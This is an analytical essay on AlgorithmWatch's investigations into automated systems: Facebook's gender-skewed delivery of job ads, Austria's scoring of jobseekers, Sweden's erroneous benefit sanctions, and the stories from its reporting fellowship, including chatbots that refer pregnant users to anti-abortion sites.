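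The evidence against Google was much weaker. The gap between its most male and most female audience never exceeded 20 percentage points, and in Germany the truck-driver ad had the highest share of women in its audience. Google also made the reporters set a price per click by hand, while Facebook set bids automatically, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The Facebook data was also incomplete, because the company suspended all the ads in Spain within hours as a "get rich quick scheme" and two in Poland as political. Journalismfund Europe, which paid for the research, nevertheless says in its summary that the split was almost total "in all countries".

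Neither Google nor Facebook answered the reporters' questions. Google suspended the reporters' advertising account a few days after receiving the questions, alleging that they had circumvented its systems, which AlgorithmWatch denies. Facebook asked for all the findings, an ordinary request from a company facing criticism. It also asked for the names of the journalists working with AlgorithmWatch, which AlgorithmWatch thought might be an attempt at intimidation. Reporters who buy ads don't need to find volunteers, but the method works only as long as the company allows it, as with the Instagram add-on that Facebook objected to a year later.

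### The equality bodies' findings

The legal experts AlgorithmWatch consulted agreed that Facebook's delivery of job ads amounted to indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one sex without adequate justification. AlgorithmWatch doubted that anyone could prove it, because the burden of proof lay with the complainant and users could not know which vacancies they had not been shown.

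Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, repeated AlgorithmWatch's experiment and took the results to regulators. In its British test, men made up 96% of the audience for a mechanic's job and women 95% for a nursery nurse's. It later tested Facebook in other countries, including France and the Netherlands. Like AlgorithmWatch, it used real vacancies from Indeed, but its pictures and wording were neutral as to sex, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026), an interview with Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann. Facebook could therefore not attribute the skew to the advertiser's choice of picture, as it could with AlgorithmWatch's test.

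Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by sex. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, the institute accepted the experiments as enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to refute but did not. The institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it. The complainants had also alleged age discrimination, but Bannor said that the institute found none.

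MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that Meta acknowledged in the case that its algorithm may use data on gender, which outside tests could only suggest. Anadolu Ajansı reports that Meta argued throughout the case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over the company.

France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025, after complaints by Global Witness and two French groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. It gave Meta three months to act, though neither body can fine the company. Meta rejected the ruling, as Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported.

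Meta has publicly defended itself by saying that it does not let advertisers target job ads by gender, but this does not address the experiments, which used no targeting. Bannor called the Dutch ruling a precedent when she spoke to Anadolu in October 2026, but did not describe any change in how Facebook delivers job ads in Europe.

AlgorithmWatch can claim to have shown the problem in Europe early, but not to have caused these rulings. The complaints relied on Global Witness's own data, and Bannor traced that research to an American scandal over housing ads.

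### "Free quality control"

Kayser-Bril later criticized some of this work. He had shown that Google's image-recognition software mistook a device in a Black man's hand for a weapon but did not make the same mistake with a white person, and the example spread widely on Twitter. He told Peteranderl, in AlgorithmWatch's article on the state of the field, that such experiments are easy and popular but "essentially just free quality control for the companies", and that he had stopped doing them. He argued that reporters who treat a problem as technical are writing for the industry, because the industry can solve technical problems. He wants them to start with the people a system affects and to ask whether technology can solve the problem at all.

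Kayser-Bril's objection that such reporting is free quality control applies best to faults that a company would like to be rid of anyway, such as mislabelling a harmless object, which embarrasses the company and earns it nothing. Facebook had less reason to fix the skew in job ads. It sells advertising by predicting clicks, so from its point of view a truck ad that reaches mostly men is working. Facebook had known of the skew since at least the Northeastern study, and Global Witness kept finding it for years after AlgorithmWatch published.

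Meta did respond to legal pressure. To settle a case brought by the US Justice Department over housing ads, it agreed to build a new system to correct discrimination in their delivery. According to CNN's report on the Dutch ruling, carried by the American broadcaster KVIA, Meta changed its algorithm for such ads in the United States but not worldwide. Since Meta could make the correction in one country, a lack of technical advice does not explain why it has not done so in others.

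The other half of his objection is stronger. The 2020 story reports thousands of ad impressions but doesn't identify a woman who missed a job. Its method could not have identified one, because a woman who was never shown an ad would not know what she had missed. The example of Real Women in Trucking suggests that reporters could instead approach an organisation of women who already drive trucks and have reason to care who hears about vacancies.

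### Austria's scores for jobseekers

Reporters can't investigate public systems by opening an advertising account, but authorities have to justify themselves in public and usually leave documents that reporters can examine. Kayser-Bril (2019) used such documents in *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* to report on the AMS, the state-owned company that helps Austrians find work.

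The AMS had paid a contractor, Synthesis Forschung, 240,000 euros to analyse past employment records and find out which characteristics best predicted whether someone would get a job. The AMS planned to use the result to score every jobseeker and sort them into three groups. People in group A supposedly needed no help. Those in group B might benefit from retraining, and those in group C, who had the poorest prospects, would get less support than group B.

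Kayser-Bril used a published paper describing the method, a written rebuttal by the AMS board member Johannes Kopf, an emailed statement from the agency and the opinions of two specialists in discrimination law. The paper showed that one of the models lowered people's scores if they were female, disabled or over 30. Having children lowered women's scores but not men's. The AMS had released only two of the 96 models it was said to use.

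*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) lists the published weights: −0.14 for being a woman, a further −0.15 for care duties (women only), and −0.67 for a health impairment. The model is a logistic regression, so a weight *w* multiplies a person's odds of finding work by *e* to the power *w*. If the model gives a man a 70% chance of finding work in the short term, his odds are 2.33 to 1. For a woman with the same record, the odds fall to 2.03 to 1 and the chance to 67%. With care duties, her chance falls to 64%. For a man with the same record and a health impairment, it is 54%. The cutoff for group A was 66%, so the woman with care duties and the man with a health impairment would both be placed in group B.

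Yet the AMS meant to spend its money on group B. A lower score could therefore bring more help to a woman near the upper line, but take support away from a woman near the lower one. This makes Kopf's defence more plausible. He did not deny that the model treated the sexes differently, but answered that the AMS was committed to spending half its resources on women and that women were under-represented in group C. His answer is weaker for disabled and older people, whose deductions were much larger. The released weights therefore show unequal treatment, but to learn who was worse off, reporters would have needed to know how many people were sent to each group and what they received there. Reporters also lacked records of who later found work, so they could not calculate false positive rates like those ProPublica published for COMPAS.

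Catherine Barnard, a legal specialist at Cambridge University, thought the AMS's system was likely to breach the EU's directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, and said that leaving caseworkers some discretion "would be no defense". The AMS maintained that it complied with all anti-discrimination rules.

The courts never settled that dispute, because the case that followed concerned data protection. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority ruled the system illegal. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban, a higher court sent the case back, and on 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, according to Eurofound (2025), the EU's agency for research on working conditions. The GDPR restricts decisions made solely by machines. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the judges found that AMS advisers still made the decisions,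 since they interviewed each jobseeker first, were trained to judge prospects and could correct the score.

This victory came too late. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had already had to delete all the data and that the project is dead. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the AMS's original argument that scoring would make it more efficient. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *An algorithm for the unemployed?* found that counselling would become more efficient only if advisers routinely adopted the computer's classification in most cases. An adviser who reassesses every case satisfies the court but saves little time. Advisers would save much more by accepting the score, like the bank clerk in Spielkamp's hypothetical example who sees 96.8 on the screen and refuses the mortgage.

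### Sweden's automatic sanctions

The dispute in Austria was over a model that worked as designed, but the Swedish Public Employment Service used software that made mistakes. People in certain programmes for the unemployed had to file a monthly report on their efforts to find work, and the software checked whether they had met their obligations. If it found that they had not, it issued a warning or withheld their benefit.

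Wills's *Sweden*, a February 2019 report for AlgorithmWatch, describes how officials noticed that the system was failing to produce letters they expected. Their review concluded that between 10% and 15% of its decisions were probably wrong. The agency switched the system off in autumn 2018 and returned the work to staff, but told neither the public nor the people affected. The public broadcaster SVT investigated and uncovered the story. Wills's account is useful for readers outside Sweden, and adds the agency's notice in reply, a trade union's reaction and comments by two researchers who had contributed to an AlgorithmWatch report on automation in Europe.

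According to the agency's notice, the system had made 500,000 automated decisions on warnings and sanctions. At an error rate of 10 to 15%, 50,000 to 75,000 of those were wrong, which is close to AlgorithmWatch's headline figure of "up to 70,000 unemployed" whose payments the algorithm stopped. But a warning doesn't stop payments, and one person can receive several decisions. Nobody has published the number of people who wrongly lost money, which could be far lower.

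The agency blamed the errors on faults in its website and problems in registering reports that people had filed by hand. It promised to correct every wrong decision if the person affected got in touch. People therefore had to report the errors themselves, though they often did not know that software had judged them and might reasonably have assumed that the sanction was correct. Wills found it unclear whether the agency could identify the faulty decisions itself.

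The agency kept automating after the failure. In the week the story broke, it announced a second system, which would decide who qualifies for subsidised employment. Budget cuts were part of the reason. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) found that 1,700 employees had lost their jobs because of the cuts, which increased the need to automate their work. By 2022 the agency was again reviewing activity reports automatically, this time according to risk, and WAPES's *Arbetsförmedlingen receives best practice award from the International Social Security Association* (2022) praises the resulting "better control without additional resources". In September 2025 Euronews (2025) reported that the agency had been tracking the online locations of thousands of claimants, who must live in Sweden and look for work there, and had identified 4,000 people at risk of losing their benefits.

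Neither the Austrian nor the Swedish story quotes an unemployed person, so both fall short of the advice Kayser-Bril later gave. The Austrian story depended on what the AMS chose to release, and the Swedish one on an error rate the Swedish agency had calculated itself. An outsider could not have measured either system the way the reporters measured Facebook. But the documents gave the reporters the authority's purpose and its own account of what went wrong, which the ad experiment could not provide.

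### Spielkamp on welfare fraud

In October 2018, some months before the Swedish story, Odenthal asked Spielkamp about Dutch local authorities that were using algorithms to identify possible welfare cheats. Spielkamp said he felt uncomfortable with the practice and expected it to spread. But he did not want large-scale fraud either, because society pays for it and the poor are more likely to bear the cost than the rich. He called it a question of justice, and thought one could judge such systems only individually, by asking how each one models fraud and which data it collects.

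He then cited *Automating Inequality*, in which the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues that authorities try out such technology on the most vulnerable. Spielkamp said the software looks for fraud by poor people, not for people who take money abroad or evade taxes.

The two concerns conflict less than they seem to. If fraud matters because honest people with little money pay for it, then a euro lost to tax evasion matters as much as a euro of wrongly claimed benefit. An authority should therefore look wherever it can recover the most money with the least harm to innocent people. That may still justify checking benefit claims, but not starting with them just because claimants already have to file monthly reports and are easy to watch.

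## The reporting fellowship and the stories it produced

Since the beginning of 2023, AlgorithmWatch has also run a reporting fellowship that pays outside journalists and researchers to investigate automated systems. The fellowship addresses the problem that such investigations take months and require people who can program or handle statistics, yet the stories often draw too few readers to cover their cost.

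Christina Elmer, an AlgorithmWatch shareholder who worked on OpenSCHUFA at Der Spiegel, described the difficulty of this reporting in *Peeking into the Black Box*, Peteranderl's AlgorithmWatch article on the state of the field. Reporters first hoped to work out an algorithm's rules from the outside, but soon gave up. A service like TikTok recommends different videos to every user, so it is hard to prove that discrimination even exists. Elmer concluded that without other sources of money, these stories lose out to other subjects.

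Her conclusion suits an organisation that raises such money, but Uli Köppen, who leads Bayerischer Rundfunk's team for automation and AI, gave a similar account. She said the subject was "massively hyped" while very few outlets put resources into it. Few people move from technical degrees into newsrooms, where the pay is often unattractive. Her team also develops products for the broadcaster, and investigations regularly disrupt its schedule. When an investigation yields no scoop, the team sometimes publishes an explanatory piece instead.

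### How the fellowship works

The fifth round ran from 10 November 2025 to 10 May 2026. AlgorithmWatch offered up to six grants of €7,400 before tax, and joint applicants had to split one. That came to about €1,230 a month for a single fellow, or half that for each member of a pair. Most fellows would have needed other income, and they were allowed to keep a newsroom job or take other grants at the same time.

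Applicants did not have to be journalists or know how to program. They had to live in the EU, in a country that has left it or is a candidate to join, or in Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland. AlgorithmWatch provided mentoring, monthly meetings and help with publication, and expected at least one piece of journalism in return. Fellows could publish with AlgorithmWatch or sell the story elsewhere, but only under a licence that lets anyone reprint it with credit. This helps a story reach more readers, but editors have less reason to pay for it when competitors can reprint it for free.

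AlgorithmWatch told applicants that they would not have to campaign, because it keeps reporting and advocacy separate. It still chooses the subjects, and one topic it suggested was the "watering down" of the EU's AI Act, a phrase that implies the Act was weakened.

Over 100 people applied for the first round of the fellowship, and AlgorithmWatch chose six. For the fifth round, it chose eight from around 150 applicants (AlgorithmWatch, 2025). By then the programme had supported 34 people, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Fellowship*.

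The first fellows mostly studied automated decisions about individuals, for instance in policing, education and Spanish public administration. The third cohort, in 2024, focused on finance. AlgorithmWatch's *New Cohort of Fellows to Research the Political Economy Behind AI* (2024) announced a turn to the supply chain of AI, including data centres and the extraction of data, because of the surge in generative AI. The fifth cohort took up surveillance and sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images), including AI-generated images of child abuse. The programme has thus moved some way from Spielkamp's original subject, since data centres and deepfakes do not make decisions about people.

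AlgorithmWatch does not appear to have announced a sixth round in 2026. Its *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Fellowship Stories* did not mention one in late November, more than two months past the calendar date of the previous year's application deadline, though that page lists articles and not calls for applications.

### Italy's temporary teachers

Pierluigi Bizzini, a freelance journalist in the fellowship's first cohort, set out to explain in AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithm that blew up Italy’s school system* why some Italian teachers saw colleagues with lower scores overtake them for short-term posts. One in five of Italy's 907,929 teachers had a short-term contract in the 2020/21 school year. These teachers used to gather in person to receive their posts, but in summer 2020 the education ministry introduced software that matches candidates' scores and preferences with vacancies.

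According to Bizzini, the software does not restore the list of candidates after it fills a post. Teachers who lose out on the first post that matches their preferences count as drop-outs and get no later offer. Suppose Anna has 90 points, Bruno 80 and Carla 60. Anna and Bruno both ask for a post in Palermo, and Anna gets it. Bruno would also accept one in Enna, but the software has already discarded him. The Enna post goes to Carla, who applied only there.

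Bizzini interviewed officials of two unions. One, Gilda degli Insegnanti, had asked the ministry for the software, but the ministry withheld the part needed for a technical analysis, so it is uncertain whether the programmers made a mistake or followed instructions. An official rule that treats an unmatched teacher as having declined would produce the same result. Giuseppe Micciché, of the other union, said that teachers often enter wrong data because the interface is confusing, so a score can be wrong before any matching starts. Bizzini gave no figure for the teachers affected beyond "thousands", quoted none of them and printed no reply from the ministry.

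Gilda had already appealed to the regional administrative court in Lazio, so the story did not cause the appeal. Italian courts had also dealt with such software before. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2020 that an earlier system had sent thousands of teachers to the wrong places in 2016, and that two judgments in 2019 had set clearer limits on automated decisions in education. Bizzini's article helps teachers understand what went wrong, but it adds little evidence that the unions already fighting the dispute could use in court.

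### People who lose their bank accounts

*False Positives* is a podcast about financial discrimination and "de-banking", in which people lose access to banking. AlgorithmWatch says it made the podcast with the news agency Agence France-Presse after a six-month investigation within the fellowship. Fellows in the 2024 cohort had planned to study how electronic identity checks affect foreigners who need a bank account, and whether Spanish insurers discriminate.

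The title refers to innocent people whom a system flags. Banks must by law look for money laundering, and they use software to pick out suspicious customers. Because launderers are rare, even fairly accurate software will flag mostly innocent people. If 1,000 of a bank's million customers launder money, and the software catches 900 of them but also flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 9,990 innocent customers.

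| | Launderers | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 |

The false positive rate is only 1%, but just 900 of the 10,890 flagged accounts belong to launderers, a positive predictive value of about 8%. If the bank closes every flagged account because a proper check would cost more than it earns from a small customer, about eleven innocent people lose their accounts for each launderer.

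This is difficult to report on. EU law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them as suspicious, so they may never learn why it acted, and the bank has a reason not to discuss the case with a journalist. Customers can describe what happened after the bank closed their account, which suits a podcast. But their stories can't establish how often software was responsible or whether foreigners fare worse than other customers with similar finances. Establishing that would require the bank's records of whom it flagged and what its checks then found. AlgorithmWatch presents the podcast as a new format and a successful collaboration, and does not credit it with any change at a bank or regulator.

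### The black market in AI-training accounts

AI companies pay people to write questions for their models and do other training tasks, often through intermediaries. One of these, Outlier, belongs to the American company Scale AI and pays the customary rate in each country, so an account registered in Spain earns far more than one registered in Kenya. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, the journalist Michael Bird and the software engineer Nathan Schepers, fellows in 2024–25, investigated Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade in such accounts.

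The reporters posed as buyers, sellers and employers. Using the name "Bartolome" and a Spanish phone number, they let a man with a Kenyan number start opening an Outlier account in that name. The man used a residential proxy, which made his internet connection appear to come from a home in Spain. Outlier sent a text message and then asked for photo identification, at which point the reporters stopped. As Bartolome, they also tried to buy an account for 70 dollars. The seller took the money, asked for and received 30 dollars more, then demanded another 50 and never handed over the account.

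The reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian, and offered workers 40% of an account's earnings to do the tasks on it. They spoke to six people from Kenya, who all claimed they could get around Outlier's location checks. One showed them a Canadian account he had worked on, and another shared images of work on an Italian one. A third complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

This is good evidence that people rent accounts to one another, but much weaker evidence of how many false accounts exist, because the reporters never obtained a working one and the claim that ten a day were possible came from the man who wanted Bartolome's identity. The article's introduction says that "criminal networks are taking over", but its last paragraph says only that the people involved may belong to such networks.

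Outlier did not answer the reporters' questions directly. A spokesperson said that every worker must pass an identity check and that the company investigates suspicious accounts. A student in Germany who works for Outlier told the reporters that the company had begun banning many more people and investigating the Facebook groups. This happened before the article appeared, so the article can't have caused it.

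### Chatbots and unwanted pregnancies

For the story that drew the clearest political response, reporters tested how chatbots answer users who report an unwanted pregnancy. Chernobylskaya (2026), one of the fellows behind the story, describes the method in *Gut gemeint, schlecht informiert*. The reporters invented a 16-year-old girl, a 28-year-old woman on probation at her job and a 36-year-old mother of two. As each persona, they put seven questions to four chatbots in German, English and Italian, for a total of 36 conversations between February and the end of April 2026. The questions were based on common Google searches, and three asked about other women's experiences. Dotto (2026), another fellow, lists the models in *Chatbots incitan a las mujeres a consultar fuentes de desinformación* as ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.8, Gemini 3 and a version of Grok 4.

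The first answers were sympathetic and mostly correct. But Moore (2026) reports in *Irish MEPs write to Health Minister as AI chatbots refer women* that at least one query in four produced a link to an anti-abortion website. Questions about experiences gave the worst results. Profemina, a counselling service with ties to the American anti-abortion organisation Heartbeat International, appeared in about 17% of responses.

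The finding about Caritas, the Catholic welfare organisation, is the most solid, because anyone can check it and it is a practical error whatever one thinks of abortion. In Germany, a woman needs a counselling certificate before an abortion and must then wait three days. Caritas has not issued these certificates since 2002, yet it appeared in 11 of the 12 German conversations alongside centres that do. A woman who follows such an answer may lose days she needs.

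Chernobylskaya also interviewed a woman who had consulted ChatGPT about her pregnancy, so the story meets Kayser-Bril's demand that reporters talk to the people a system affects. The woman, Veronika, then 26, had asked for German research on whether women regret an abortion. One of the three sources in the answer came from a network of abortion opponents that had taken a study's figures out of context. ChatGPT turned those figures into a statement that most women feel guilt and shame, without identifying who had written the text.

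The percentages are less reliable than these examples. The reporters held only one conversation for each combination of persona, language and chatbot, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day. Nine conversations per chatbot are also too few to rank the chatbots reliably. Companies often replace their models, so the figures apply to the particular versions tested in the spring of 2026. Websites change too. An American activist told Salon (2026) that the techniques websites use to rise in search results currently work on chatbots as well, and that activists were rewording their pages accordingly. There is evidence of the general problem beyond this test, though, since *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical “Abortion Pill Reversal”*, by the American watchdog group Campaign for Accountability, describes a similar fault.

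On 10 September 2026, Moore reported that two Irish members of the European Parliament had asked their health minister to have chatbots tested with questions about Ireland, a country the fellows had not covered. Then 68 members put three written questions to the European Commission, according to InfoVaticana's *68 eurodiputados cuestionan que los chatbots remitan a webs provida* (2026). They asked whether such chatbots might be a "systemic risk" under EU law, and whether the Commission knew of AlgorithmWatch's report. The members named the report, so its influence on them is unusually easy to establish. The Commission had not replied by 25 October.

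ADF International, a Christian legal organisation, called the questions an attempt at censorship and said that answers should not be biased towards abortion. A representative of Heartbeat International said that the critics simply disliked seeing pregnancy centres among the answers. This objection is reasonable if critics want such links removed, but much weaker if they want them labelled, since a chatbot could mention Profemina and state who is behind it.

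The Epoch Times, an American newspaper, ran its own test and found that ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and Gemini all listed abortion, adoption and continuing the pregnancy as options. The fellows had also found that most first answers set out the options, but they criticised the websites and counselling centres to which the chatbots sent people.

### What short grants can sustain

In six months, a fellow can interview union officials, answer advertisements under a false name or hold 36 conversations with chatbots. The fellowship is too short for repeating the chatbot test whenever a company releases a new model, which is the only way to find out whether the problem persists. A freelancer whose grant has ended also has little reason to follow an appeal through an Italian court. Köppen's salaried team can return to a subject and reuse its tools, but its four-week limit gives it less time than a fellow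 has.

Experience is also easily lost when fellows move on. AlgorithmWatch has kept some of it through Naiara Bellio, a first-cohort fellow who later became the contact for applicants.

Donor funding frees reporters from having to attract a large audience, a requirement that ends such projects in newsrooms. But if a sponsor withdraws, the programme could end for everyone, while a newsroom that loses interest takes only its own reporters off the subject. Changing the theme every year also interrupts coverage, though less severely. Nobody took over the finance theme from the 2024 reporters, even though banks still screen their customers.

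The Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that funds journalism, offered up to $20,000 over ten months for reporting on AI anywhere in the world, according to Peteranderl's 2023 article. That is up to $2,000 a month, well above AlgorithmWatch's rate in 2025–26, and it gave reporters four more months to gather evidence.

There is little evidence that the fellows' stories have changed the systems they describe. In its summaries of 25 stories, including the podcast, AlgorithmWatch does not attribute a new law or an abandoned system to any of them. One story concerns a Dutch crime-prediction system that the police had already dropped in early 2026, after a damning internal report. Such summaries would not usually record later effects, and nobody seems to have the job of looking for them. Still, the grants for the fifth round totalled at most €44,400, probably less than the cost of employing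 one experienced reporter for a year. If the Commission obliges the chatbot companies to label their sources, the chatbot story alone would justify the expense.
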